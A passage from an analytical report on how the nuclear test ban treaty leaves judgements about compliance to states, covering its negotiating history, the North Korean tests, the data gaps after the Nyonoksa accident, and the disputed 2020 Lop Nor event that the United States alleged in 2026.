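The treaty also leaves each government free to hold its own view. No article requires a party to accept the Council's opinion, and the Protocol leaves final judgement on the nature of any event to states. Article IX lets a party withdraw on six months' notice if "it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. So if only 28 members supported Ardia's request, there would be no inspection, but Belmar would not have been cleared. Ardia could still accuse Belmar, impose its own lawful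 sanctions or even leave the treaty.

The claim that the Council decides nothing about compliance is harder to defend, though the wording gives it some support. The drafters told the Council to "consider" and "address" concerns about compliance, but to "take a decision" on an inspection request and to "consider and decide" on penalties for abusive requests, so they evidently knew how to ask for a decision. And since the Conference can suspend a state's rights for failing to fix a problem, the Council could recommend suspension without settling whether there had been a test.

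But paragraph 65 requires the Council to address concerns about whether non-compliance "has occurred". Collective measures under Article V are for cases of non-compliance with the basic obligations, so the Council would have to believe that there had been a breach before recommending them. In an urgent case, Article V also lets the Council send the UN "relevant information and conclusions". Even the State Department's *Letter of Submittal* (1997), which went to Clinton with the analysis, says that the Council addresses concerns about non-compliance and determines whether further action may be necessary.

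The more natural reading is that the Council can reach a collective political judgement without binding any government to share it. If 34 states voted to recommend sanctions against Belmar for a nuclear test, they would have judged that Belmar broke the treaty, whether or not the resolution used the word "decide". The American analysis is also one government's explanation to its own legislature, and other parties need not agree with it. The Council does not exist yet, so there is no practice to settle the point.

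### The risk of asking in public

A political judgement depends on what governments can persuade each other to believe, and they could start arguing well before any inspection. Few rules cover that early stage. Experts in the Preparatory Commission's Working Group B began drafting guidelines and template letters for clarification requests in 2002. According to Chalmers and Wingo, the group shelved the work a year later and has not returned to it.

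To see how governments might respond to such requests, Chalmers and Wingo looked at the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. Some quiet inquiries worked. In 2003, Britain reported that it had asked other governments in confidence about apparent gaps in their chemical weapons declarations and had resolved some of its concerns. Some governments invited British officials to visit a site, and others corrected their declarations.

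Formal, more public proceedings went worse. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing crop-eating insects from an aircraft. Eighty-one parties to the biological weapons ban met to discuss the complaint but reached no definite conclusion. In 2022 Russia used the same procedure to accuse Ukraine and the United States of biological weapons work. It submitted 23 working papers and 184 pages of scanned documents, and some of the evidence it had earlier shown the Americans was too blurred to read. That meeting also ended without agreement. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, 45 states formally questioned Russia under the chemical weapons treaty. Russia replied by releasing confidential correspondence and asking its own questions, many about Navalny's treatment in Germany.

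None of the formal cases in the study had produced a clear statement on whether a state had complied. Chalmers and Wingo warn that a government acting in bad faith can use formal proceedings to spread doubt. The test ban is open to this tactic because it sets no limit on the questions a state may ask or the material it may submit, and it penalises abuse of inspection requests but not of requests for clarification. If Ardia asked Belmar a question, for example, Belmar could respond with fifty about Ardia's laboratories.

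However, the comparison between quiet and public inquiries is not quite fair, because Britain's quiet successes concerned matters such as incomplete declarations, while the public cases involved grave accusations between hostile governments. Quiet talks might have failed in those cases too. Chalmers and Wingo themselves doubt that states could easily deal with a suspected nuclear explosion through low-level, informal contacts.

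Ardia would have an advantage over most of the accusers in these cases because it could point to monitoring data that every party already had. The study suggests that neutral technical evidence helps an accuser win support. Forty-five states joined the questions about Navalny after the chemical weapons organisation had confirmed the nerve agent. Only seven formally asked Russia about its alleged use of riot control agents in Ukraine, where the organisation had drawn no conclusion about the substances. The explanation is plausible, but two cases that differ in so many other ways are weak evidence for it.

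Chalmers and Wingo would like governments to discuss now what they expect from clarification and what would count as misuse. They do not recommend strict rules, which could hinder states facing a real nuclear test. India, Israel and Pakistan, whose ratifications the treaty still needs, wanted clarification to be compulsory before the Council considered an inspection.

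## Why did the negotiators leave judgement to states?

The negotiators largely inherited this arrangement. By 1977, nineteen years before the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain expected each government to decide for itself whether a seismic event was a nuclear test. When formal talks opened in 1994, delegations argued about how much help a government should get with that decision, what evidence it could present to other governments, and how many governments had to approve an inspection.

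### The scientists in Geneva

Soviet and Western scientists first tried to agree on how to monitor a test ban at a conference in Geneva in 1958. *The GSE Story* (Console 2025) describes a British proposal there for a network, never built, of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. It would have identified about 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to investigate the rest. The Soviet side expected about 20 such cases a year and the American side about 100.

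Experts continued to meet occasionally until 1973. Two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, then concluded that such meetings would never produce a working system and that scientists needed a permanent group with a political mandate. In July 1976 the forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament created one, the Group of Scientific Experts. The group was to specify a global network of seismic stations, the communication links, and the centres that would help detect, locate and identify events.

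In *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, the Canadian member, Basham (1977), described confidentially how the Group saw those centres. The "key item", Basham wrote, was of course that national agencies would make the final decisions on the nature of an event. The Soviet expert made clear that if the Soviet Union hosted a centre, identification would remain a national task, with the exchanged data as an additional source. Basham had no doubt that the Americans would also insist on national decisions, and described the British position as similar. The Swedes agreed in private, though in formal statements they pressed for the centres to collect a great deal of data for identifying events.

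Members had very different ideas of what a centre should do before governments took over:

| Who favoured it | What an international centre would do |
|---|---|
| Britain | Locate events and pass on any other measurements it received |
| Canada | Also carry out a first screening for earthquakes and collate the measurements that help tell them from explosions |
| The American expert, in private | Share the work among regional centres, which might also hold full recordings for national groups to use |
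| Finland and Norway, as Basham understood them | Analyse all available data in detail, as a "super data centre" that would itself achieve verification |

Basham suspected that the Finns and Norwegians had not thought through the practicalities. The IDC that states eventually built does much of the detailed analysis the Nordic experts wanted and the screening Canada proposed, but it leaves judgement to states, which was the British, American and Soviet position.

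The Group never formally discussed how governments would use the data to verify a treaty, because its terms of reference did not cover this. Basham (1977), in *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, records that Sweden had proposed a "consultative committee" of the treaty's members, chaired by the UN Secretary-General, to discuss compliance. Japan had proposed a "verification committee", which would apparently have analysed seismic data as well. Basham asked the Swedish and Japanese experts how these bodies would reach decisions and got no clear answer. Japan's foreign ministry seemed to have come up with its proposal without consulting the Japanese seismologist in the Group.

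Soviet delegates objected even to the term "national centres" and accepted a longer phrase about centres under the "complete control" of the state where they were located. They also insisted on having more than one international centre, including one in the Soviet Union. Several colleagues replied that one was enough on scientific grounds. The Group's draft recommended more than one for reliability, and Basham could not work out the Soviet motive.

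The Group's third report, which the Conference on Disarmament (1984) circulated, kept the same division of labour. It described the data exchange as a way to assist states "in their national verification". International centres would process the data for participating states to use. Experts from 30 countries took part in this phase, and the Group adopted the report unanimously.

Three large trials followed. In 1984 stations mainly sent basic measurements, such as the arrival time and strength of a signal, over the network that weather services use. In 1991 they also sent full recordings. Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results of these two trials. The third trial, which began in January 1995, tested a single data centre. In the trial's second year, 43 primary and 87 auxiliary stations were sending it data, according to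 a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament.

The diplomats were writing the treaty while a prototype of the IDC was running. The trials mostly used natural earthquakes, so they could test whether a centre could collect and process data quickly enough, but not whether governments would agree about a suspected explosion.

### How much should the data centre say?

Negotiations began in January 1994, after the UN General Assembly backed them unanimously. *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, explains that the first chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, wanted to finish by the spring of 1995. France and China had domestic reasons to prevent an agreement before 1996.

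Delegations first had to decide who would run the system. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reports that Sweden, Egypt and Brazil wanted to give the whole job to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already inspected civilian nuclear plants. The United States and China strongly opposed this. The agency presented its case four times, but delegations settled on a separate organisation in the same city. The opponents may have wanted to avoid an agency accustomed to assessing compliance, but this is conjecture.

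According to the same history, one of the five main disputes in the negotiations was how much analysis and interpretation the IDC should provide. The United States wanted the IDC to do much of the heavy computing that most countries would otherwise have to do themselves, and to give every party equal access to the results, but the purpose was still to support each country's own verification. Americans were also well placed to shape the details. An American, Ralph Alewine, coordinated the talks on the technical side of the IDC, according to the negotiating committee's final report to the Conference on Disarmament.

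The interests of countries without strong laboratories are inferred here from their situation, not from what they said. A government with no seismologists can do little with raw recordings, so it benefits from a centre that explains what they probably mean. A government with its own sensors and analysts needs that explanation less, and it risks having an international statement contradict its own conclusion in public.

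But expertise does not fully explain how countries divided. Norway supplied the scientific secretary of the Group of Scientific Experts, yet Norwegian experts seemed to favour the most ambitious centre. In 1977 the clearest supporters of letting states decide were three nuclear powers.

The final text is a compromise between the two sides, in which the IDC offers screening and expert help but gives no verdicts. Article IV also promises all parties an "equal right of verification" whatever their technical and financial means. According to the American commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, this right covers only the treaty's international measures. On that reading, it does not extend to satellites and other national sources of information, where the differences between countries were greatest.

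### Whose intelligence counts?

The treaty calls these national sources "national technical means", but delegations disagreed about what the term covered. Some took it to mean only satellites and sensors much like those in the international network. Others included intercepted communications, and the broadest interpretation under debate extended to spies and leaks.

The United States, Russia and many European countries wanted governments to be free to use such information. They argued that a cheat could study the published network, work out how likely it was to detect an explosion, and design one that would escape detection. A cheat could not work out the chance of being caught reliably without knowing what other governments' satellites might see.

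China and Pakistan objected that only a few countries had these capabilities and could use them selectively. Pakistan's foreign minister warned of information that could be "subjective, selective and unreliable". China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, contrasted such information with the international network, which he called "relatively objective and just". Both countries also feared that the treaty would make spying respectable. China accepted that satellite images were useful, so it asked for satellites to be part of the international network, where everyone would see the results, but most delegations did not want to pay for them.

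Many non-aligned countries took a middle position. Several could accept national information if data from the international network supported it. Pakistan itself agreed that a country facing an inspection request should be able to use national information in its defence.

France proposed accepting both kinds of evidence but giving them different weight. An Australian draft shows how such a rule could have worked. An inspection requested using data from the international network would go ahead unless two-thirds of the Executive Council voted against it, while one requested using only national information would need two-thirds to vote in favour. On Australia's proposed 41-member council, the first kind of request would have gone ahead if 14 members did not vote against it, while the second would have needed 28 votes in favour.

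South Africa built on the French idea by proposing that the organisation have an "objective" role in evaluating national information. This would have changed the division of labour more than any other compromise in the talks. International staff would have had to say how far they trusted a government's satellite images or sensor data, and an unfavourable opinion could have defeated the accusation.

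The United States rejected both compromises and called the issue a "treaty breaker". The Acronym Institute accepts that Washington sincerely wanted strong verification, but suggests that Washington's most pressing worry may have been the Senate. There were hints that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would refuse to certify the treaty as verifiable unless it clearly allowed them to use their own information.

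Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, who chaired the talks in 1996, largely gave the Americans what they wanted. His text allowed governments to use technical information obtained in line with generally recognised principles of international law. Russia understood that condition to exclude espionage. The text also mentioned respect for state sovereignty, at the request of countries that disliked the provision. According to the American commentary, these words add no new restriction.

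In August Ramaker assured delegations that inspection requests would have to be based on objective information, and China accepted the wording. Council members might still give network data more weight in practice, since they can all check it. But that is up to them, because the treaty does not rank it above other evidence.

A related proposal would also have given the secretariat more say. Some countries wanted a compulsory round of consultation and technical evaluation before any vote on an inspection. The Director-General would have reported the result, and the Council would have based its decision on that report. According to the Federation of American Scientists text, other countries objected that the Council would have to wait while short-lived traces of an explosion disappeared. The compromise lets the Director-General's inquiry run while the Council considers the request. The secretariat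 checks that the request is complete, but it does not have to assess how convincing the evidence is or write a technical evaluation of the inspectors' report afterwards.

### From 26 votes to 30

Having given way on national information, China concentrated on making inspections harder to start. This was the last issue the negotiators resolved.

Under what delegates called a "red light" rule, an inspection would go ahead unless the Council stopped it, while under a "green light" rule it could begin only if the Council approved. The United States ideally wanted a red light, with a majority needed to stop an inspection, because a long political argument would give a cheat time to destroy evidence. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and several non-aligned countries wanted a green light, with two-thirds or even three-quarters of the Council in favour. They feared that rivals would use inspections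 to harass them or to look inside military sites.

Iran and Australia suggested splitting the inspection into two phases. The first, with visual searches, overflights and extra monitoring, would start almost automatically, and under Iran's proposal only three-quarters of the Council could prevent it. The second, more intrusive phase would need approval from two-thirds of the Council.

Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996 required a simple majority, or 26 of the Council's 51 members, to approve an inspection. The Americans thought this too strict but indicated they could "live with it". Sha replied that launching an inspection was a matter of substance, which under the treaty generally required a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. In June Britain, France, Russia and China were willing to accept three-fifths, but the United States refused to go above a simple majority. Ramaker left the figure unchanged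 in his text of 28 June.

The Americans had insisted that nobody reopen that text, but in early August they had to negotiate over it with China, because Sha made clear that China could not sign without a higher threshold. Under pressure from the other nuclear powers as well, the United States accepted 30 votes, halfway between 26 and 34 and just below three-fifths of 51. Ramaker presented the change as one of several "procedural" corrections, although the Acronym Institute calls it the only substantive amendment to the June text.

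Short deadlines gave the Americans some protection against delay. So did the "red light" rule, under which an inspection continues after the progress report unless a majority votes to stop it.

The negotiators disagreed about when to look for evidence, not about who should decide what it proved. The Council has a part in both, so the two questions are easy to confuse. The United States wanted a lower threshold for starting inspections than China did, but it also insisted that neither the secretariat nor the Council could settle whether a country had complied.

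### Which reasons are on record?

**Sovereignty** is the reason documented over the longest period, from the national positions of 1977 to the treaty's requirement that verification fully respect the sovereignty of states. Governments distrusted political bodies as well as technical ones. Several worried about bias and vetoes at the United Nations, and the negotiators removed an earlier draft's references to the General Assembly and the Security Council. But sovereignty explains only part of the arrangement, because it gives governments a reason to refuse to be bound by a secretariat's conclusions but not a reason to stop the secretariat from stating non-binding ones.

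The wish to protect secret intelligence explains more. The historical accounts document pressure from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and the American refusal to let the organisation weigh national information. A secretariat with the authority to judge whether an event was a nuclear test would have wanted to see whatever evidence governments held. If it judged without that evidence, it might contradict a government that knew more but could not explain why it disagreed. This last point is an interpretation, though it fits the American position well.

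According to the record, equal access also mattered a great deal, especially to China, Pakistan and other non-aligned countries. Equal access is a good reason to send every government the same data, but a weak reason to withhold a common assessment, because governments without their own analysts would benefit most from one.

Cost helps explain the limits on sensors and staff. Some delegations refused to pay for satellites and questioned the expense of monitoring radioactive noble gases. The United States wanted noble gas monitoring at all 80 radionuclide stations but settled for an initial 40, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 1977 Basham had estimated that even a modest data exchange would require two person-years of work and $60,000 a year from Canada. Cost explains much less about why the staff may not state a conclusion, since stating one adds little expense once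 analysts have studied an event.

Another reason was **speed**. The recorded objection to making the Council wait for the Director-General's technical evaluation was the delay, which has nothing to do with distrust of the staff. But the need for speed would not have prevented the secretariat from giving its opinion after an inspection, when the urgency had passed.

The remaining reason, protecting **the secretariat's neutrality**, is a later interpretation. The organisation depends on its members for money and for access to their monitoring stations, so accusing one of them could put both at risk. The treaty forbids staff to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them, but these rules do not show that negotiators withheld the power to judge in order to keep the staff neutral. Neutrality could even have been an argument for giving them that power,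 since governments that would dismiss an American or Chinese conclusion might accept one from an impartial body.

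## What happened when disputed events tested the arrangement?

The test ban's division of labour has worked best when states had the least to decide. North Korea announced all six of its nuclear tests, and each was large enough for stations around the world to record. Smaller, undeclared events have been much harder to deal with, especially the 2020 event behind the American accusation in February 2026 that China had secretly tested a nuclear device.

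### Six tests that nobody denied

| North Korean test | Magnitude at the IDC | Radioactive xenon that scientists tied to the test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Yes, after two weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | Yes, after about eight weeks |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | None confirmed |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | None confirmed |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | None confirmed |

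Governments got their first estimates within an hour or two. On the day of the 2009 test, CTBTO (2009) reported that 23 primary seismic stations had recorded it, compared with 13 in 2006. The first analysis narrowed the origin to an area of 860 square kilometres, small enough for an inspection request.

The radioactive evidence was much patchier. In 2006 a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, detected xenon-133 two weeks after the explosion. By 2009 the network had 22 noble gas systems, up from 10, and some were close to North Korea. The CTBTO expected a faster result, but the network found nothing.

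By the strict scientific standard, then, the network's own data proved that the explosion was nuclear in only two of the six cases. Governments did not wait for that proof. Five days after the 2006 test, the UN Security Council condemned it and imposed sanctions, before anyone had found the xenon at Yellowknife. Governments could also consider that North Korea had announced the test beforehand and confirmed it afterwards. In 2009, international staff relying only on their own instruments would have been unable to say whether the explosion was nuclear or a very large chemical one.

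The secretariat went beyond reporting its measurements. On the day of the 2009 test its head, Tibor Tóth, called North Korea's action "a serious violation of the norm" against testing. In technical findings published the same day, the organisation left the "final verdict" to member states and said its analysts had not yet confirmed that the signal was man-made. Tóth was evidently relying on North Korea's announcement. The announcement was true, so this did no harm, but the head of a reporting body had condemned a state before its analysts had finished identifying the event.

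North Korea's claim that its 2017 device was a hydrogen bomb remained unresolved. *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017), from NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation that watches for nuclear tests, explains that seismic data alone cannot confirm the claim, although a larger explosion makes it more credible. The test ban covers every kind of nuclear explosion, so judging the test against the ban did not require settling the claim.

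### A claim of two hidden tests in 2010

In 2012 Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish specialist in airborne radioactivity, argued from unusual radioisotope readings that North Korea had carried out two small, unannounced nuclear tests in April and May 2010. Brumfiel reported in *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010* that some weapons experts were sceptical, and that two more tests would have doubled the country's known total at the time.

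Seismologists had recorded no explosion that could explain the radioisotopes. De Geer cited an estimate that a well-coupled explosion in North Korea (one in close contact with the surrounding rock) could be as large as 50 tonnes of TNT and still escape seismic detection abroad. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, checked this estimate against recordings from Mudanjiang, a sensitive station in north-eastern China that is not part of the International Monitoring System.

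They used waveform cross-correlation, which takes the recording of a known explosion as a template, slides it along a continuous record, and measures at each moment how closely the two shapes match. In a trial with the 2006 test as the template, the correlation jumped to 0.20 at the time of the 2009 test. With the 2009 test as the template, it never rose above 0.07 on the five days in 2010 that fitted De Geer's scenarios. They concluded that no well-coupled explosion above about a ton had taken place near the test site on those days.

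This is strong evidence against the claim, but it has two limits. A template finds only explosions close to the original one, so the search could not rule out explosions that small elsewhere in the country. An explosion inside a large cavity would also have sent out weaker waves. The CTBTO counts ten testing occasions since 1996: two by India, two by Pakistan and North Korea's six declared tests. It therefore does not include 2010.

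Schaff and colleagues also distinguish the smallest explosion a network can reliably detect on any day from the smallest that would show up when someone who knows the date searches the best available recording. The second can be far smaller than the first, which became important in the dispute over China.

### The stations that went silent

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. Three seismic stations and one infrasound station in the monitoring network recorded it. The explosion did not look like a weapon test, but foreign governments wanted to know what had exploded, and they might have learned this from radioactive traces in the air.

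Two days later the network's radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to Vienna. Stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. Lassina Zerbo, who then headed the CTBTO, said the operators had reported communication and network problems. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said supplying the data was voluntary. Dubna and Kirov were transmitting again within about ten days, and Zerbo said they were sending the missing data.

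Nobody has publicly proved that Russia switched the stations off, though four faults in a few days would be a remarkable coincidence. Either way, the reporting half of the arrangement depends on the states that own the sensors. Digital signatures guard against altered data, but not against a station that stops transmitting. Neighbouring seismic stations can often fill a gap, but a missing radionuclide station is harder to replace because the wind may not carry radioactive air to another one.

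Like Russia, China has faced this suspicion as a host. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), notes that a 2020 State Department report described China as blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

The United States, not the CTBTO, announced what had caused the Nyonoksa accident. In October 2019 a State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told a UN committee that a nuclear reaction had taken place while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

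### An accusation and two statements

On 6 February 2026, DiNanno, by then under secretary of state for arms control, also accused China, telling the Conference on Disarmament that it had carried out a "yield-producing" nuclear test on 22 June 2020, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Earlier American reports had expressed concern about activity at Lop Nor, China's test site in Xinjiang. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls the speech the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

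DiNanno said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy enters the rock as seismic waves. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing.

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, answered press enquiries on the day of the speech. On 17 February an assistant secretary of state, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the alleged test as 9:18 UTC and its magnitude as 2.75. Floyd issued a second statement the same day. The two texts, which CTBTO (2026) and CTBTO (2026) published separately, differ in every important respect:

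| | 6 February | 17 February |
|---|---|---|
| What the network can do from about 500 tonnes of TNT upwards | "Detecting" nuclear test explosions | "Identifying" events consistent with such explosions |
| What it recorded on 22 June 2020 | No event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" | Two "very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart |
| Conclusion | More detailed analyses "have not altered that determination" | With this data alone, "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence" |

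The change from "detecting" to "identifying" matters most. The network detected the two events even though Floyd put them "far below" the 500-tonne level, so 500 tonnes cannot be the smallest explosion it can detect near Lop Nor. The figure is better understood as the smallest explosion the network can reliably identify as a test. It can also hold only if nobody has muffled the explosion.

The two statements are compatible only if "consistent with" a nuclear test is read narrowly, to mean that an event positively looked like one. On that reading, two faint tremors of unknown origin did not qualify. But in ordinary usage, an unexplained event is consistent with several causes, including an explosion.

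Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change hard to explain and suggests that American officials may have been in touch with the secretariat. A simpler explanation may be that the CTBTO had more precise information about when the alleged test took place. It had only the date on 6 February, but on 17 February it had the time to the minute. Analysts who know the minute can look for signals too weak for routine processing to identify as an event.

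Routine processing had indeed found very little. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, found only one event in the IDC's reviewed bulletin for a wide area around Lop Nor that day. It came at 10:38 UTC, 80 minutes after the alleged test, and its magnitude was 3.87, which Kitov considers too strong for anyone to mistake for the test. A government that read only the bulletin would have had no reason to suspect that anything had happened at 9:18.

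### Had the secretariat already judged?

Floyd's first statement was a judgement, though not one of the final judgements that the Protocol reserves for states. In it, Floyd told the public what the day's events did not look like and called this a determination.

The first statement also went further than the IDC's own rules would have. Event screening drops an event only when there is evidence that it was not an explosion, and these two tremors were too small to be screened at all. The statement in effect treated the lack of evidence for an explosion as a finding that there had been none.

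Floyd had some excuse, because journalists were asking about a grave accusation against a major power and silence would also have looked like an answer. The statement did give the 500-tonne limit and addressed reports of tests "in the hundreds of tonnes", which was close to DiNanno's wording. Even so, Floyd could have kept to the facts by saying that the reviewed bulletin listed no event at Lop Nor that day and that the network could not reliably identify explosions below about 500 tonnes.

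Readers took the statement as a verdict. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Rodgers and Bermudez quoted it to confirm their own search, which had found no seismic event at the site. They had searched earthquake databases and found only a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away, at 6:38 p.m. local time (10:38 UTC). The time makes it almost certainly the event in Kitov's bulletin. Their search had the same blind spot as the first statement, so neither could really confirm the other.

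### One station in Kazakhstan

The public American case rests mainly on a signal from Makanchi, an International Monitoring System station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nor. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). Six days later in Geneva, Yeaw more cautiously called it "a probable explosion", the Star Tribune reported. Yeaw had compared the signal with signals from past explosions and earthquakes, and thought it came from a single charge. Mines usually fire many charges in sequence.

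NORSAR studied the same signal and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces mainly compressional waves, while an earthquake is a sideways slip and usually produces stronger shear waves. The Makanchi recording had strong compressional waves, which fits an explosion. But Liang quotes NORSAR's warning that earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when there is only one good station.

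Another seismologist, Steven Gibbons, pointed to an earlier signal in the American recording, in a post that Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reproduces. It arrived about ten seconds before the signal that the Americans had lined up with the first waves from known earthquakes, and came from a similar direction. The two signals are presumably the CTBTO's two events. If so, anyone who argues for a single explosion has to explain the other signal.

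Kitov reprocessed three days of the network's data with the template method and found 30 possible events in the region, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests mining and other industrial work. No analyst had reviewed the software's list, so some of the events may not be real. Kitov wrote without knowing the exact time of the alleged test and did not try to identify it. Even so, the result means that a tremor of this size near Lop Nor is not in itself unusual. The IDC's bulletin for the region becomes incomplete below about magnitude 4.

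Seismologists can say much more about an event when its signal is stronger. On 27 February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to the test site. Because magnitude is logarithmic, its waves were roughly a hundred times as strong as those of the disputed event. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared the 2022 recordings with older ones and found that the event resembled the region's earthquakes more than China's past nuclear tests.

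Satellite images did not help either. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that the site is large and that a test in a tunnel need not leave any trace visible in satellite images.

The shared data narrowed the dispute a good deal. After 17 February, Americans, Norwegians and the CTBTO were all discussing the same moment and the same faint signals, and a large test without muffling had been ruled out, but they still disagreed about what had caused the signals. China did not join this discussion. On 25 February a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the CTBTO's two events, and its spokesperson, Mao Ning, again called the accusation "entirely groundless" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026).

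### How large, if it was an explosion?

NORSAR estimated that an ordinary, well-coupled explosion with this signal would have had a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes, as Osugi reports. To allow for decoupling, analysts multiply that yield by a factor that depends on the cavity. Liang takes factors of 20 to 40 for hard rock and 70 for salt from the National Academies' 2012 review. Kitov gives 5 to 10 for long cavities such as tunnels, based on chemical explosions. The possible yields therefore vary enormously:

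| Assumed setting | Factor | Yield implied by the signal |
|---|---|---|
| In close contact with rock | 1 | 3–15 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5–10 | 15–150 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 60–600 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 210–1,050 tonnes |

Specialists disagree even about the geology. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nor well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's known tests there took place in granite and other rock.

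*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), multiplies a starting figure of 10 tonnes by the muffling factors for hard rock, which gives 200 to 400 tonnes. It then argues that a yield this high strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This argument is close to circular, because the yield is high only if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the belief that it was hiding a nuclear test. If the explosion wasn't muffled, the signal fits a chemical blast of a few tonnes.

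SWP also describes the two signals as explosions beneath the test site, though it says the second may have been the collapse of the cavity left by the explosion. The CTBTO called them events, and Osugi puts the coordinates it gave well over 100 kilometres from the site. A collapse would have to follow the explosion, but according to Gibbons the Americans treated the later signal as the explosion. None of this rules out a test. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive, and it is right that the United States could help by releasing more evidence. Yeaw would not tell Brumfiel whether there was further intelligence.

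SWP also argues that China has offered no convincing alternative explanation. This deserves some weight, but not much, because a government that had tested nothing might not know what caused a magnitude 2.75 tremor in a desert.

### What could inspectors have found?

In both statements, Floyd pointed out that the treaty provides ways of dealing with smaller explosions, but only after it enters into force. Osugi thinks consultation, an inspection or advance notice of large chemical explosions might have resolved the matter. Advance notice would probably not have helped, because the treaty's voluntary scheme covers chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, far above NORSAR's estimate for a well-coupled blast.

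A prompt inspection at the right place could have done more. Inspectors who reached the cavity in July 2020 could have looked for radioactive xenon and other fresh fission products. If they had found a recently blasted tunnel with no such traces, China would have had much better evidence than a denial. Kitov expects gas from a nuclear explosion in hard rock to seep out through cracks, and thinks only a thick salt deposit could hold it in completely.

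Choosing the area to inspect would have been difficult. The CTBTO's two sets of coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, and an inspection area can be no more than 50 kilometres across. An American request that relied on those coordinates would have covered one location at most and missed the Lop Nor test site. To send inspectors there, the United States would have had to justify a different area with its own technical information, show that information to the Executive Council, and win 30 votes.

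The delay would also have mattered, because the United States made its accusation more than five and a half years after the event. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, so none would have been left. Some fission products, such as caesium-137, last for decades, but inspectors would probably have had to drill for them, and would have needed to know where the cavity was.

Governments can arrange visits without the treaty, but they have not managed to in this case. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada test site, and according to SWP, China and Russia declined. Yeaw said in Geneva that China had also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows them to its own test site. Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese sites.

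### What governments did without an answer

The public evidence has changed little since March 2026. In May, Ashtakala's *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026) still called it inconclusive. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) said that the CTBTO had "not been able to substantiate" the American allegations. That is accurate, but it makes it sound as if the organisation's job is to confirm a government's accusation.

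The United States acted on its own conclusion. In March, DiNanno told Congress that covert Chinese and Russian tests were giving both countries a major advantage, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that Washington was preparing to resume underground testing. The same month, American officials described a larger Chinese programme. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests in recent years.

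By September the American and Chinese governments were quietly discussing China's growing arsenal, amid American doubts that China was observing the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the experiment imitated the kind of muffled test China is accused of conducting. The results could help with the weakest part of the American case, recognising such an explosion from a faint signal.

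### Accusations with nothing to check

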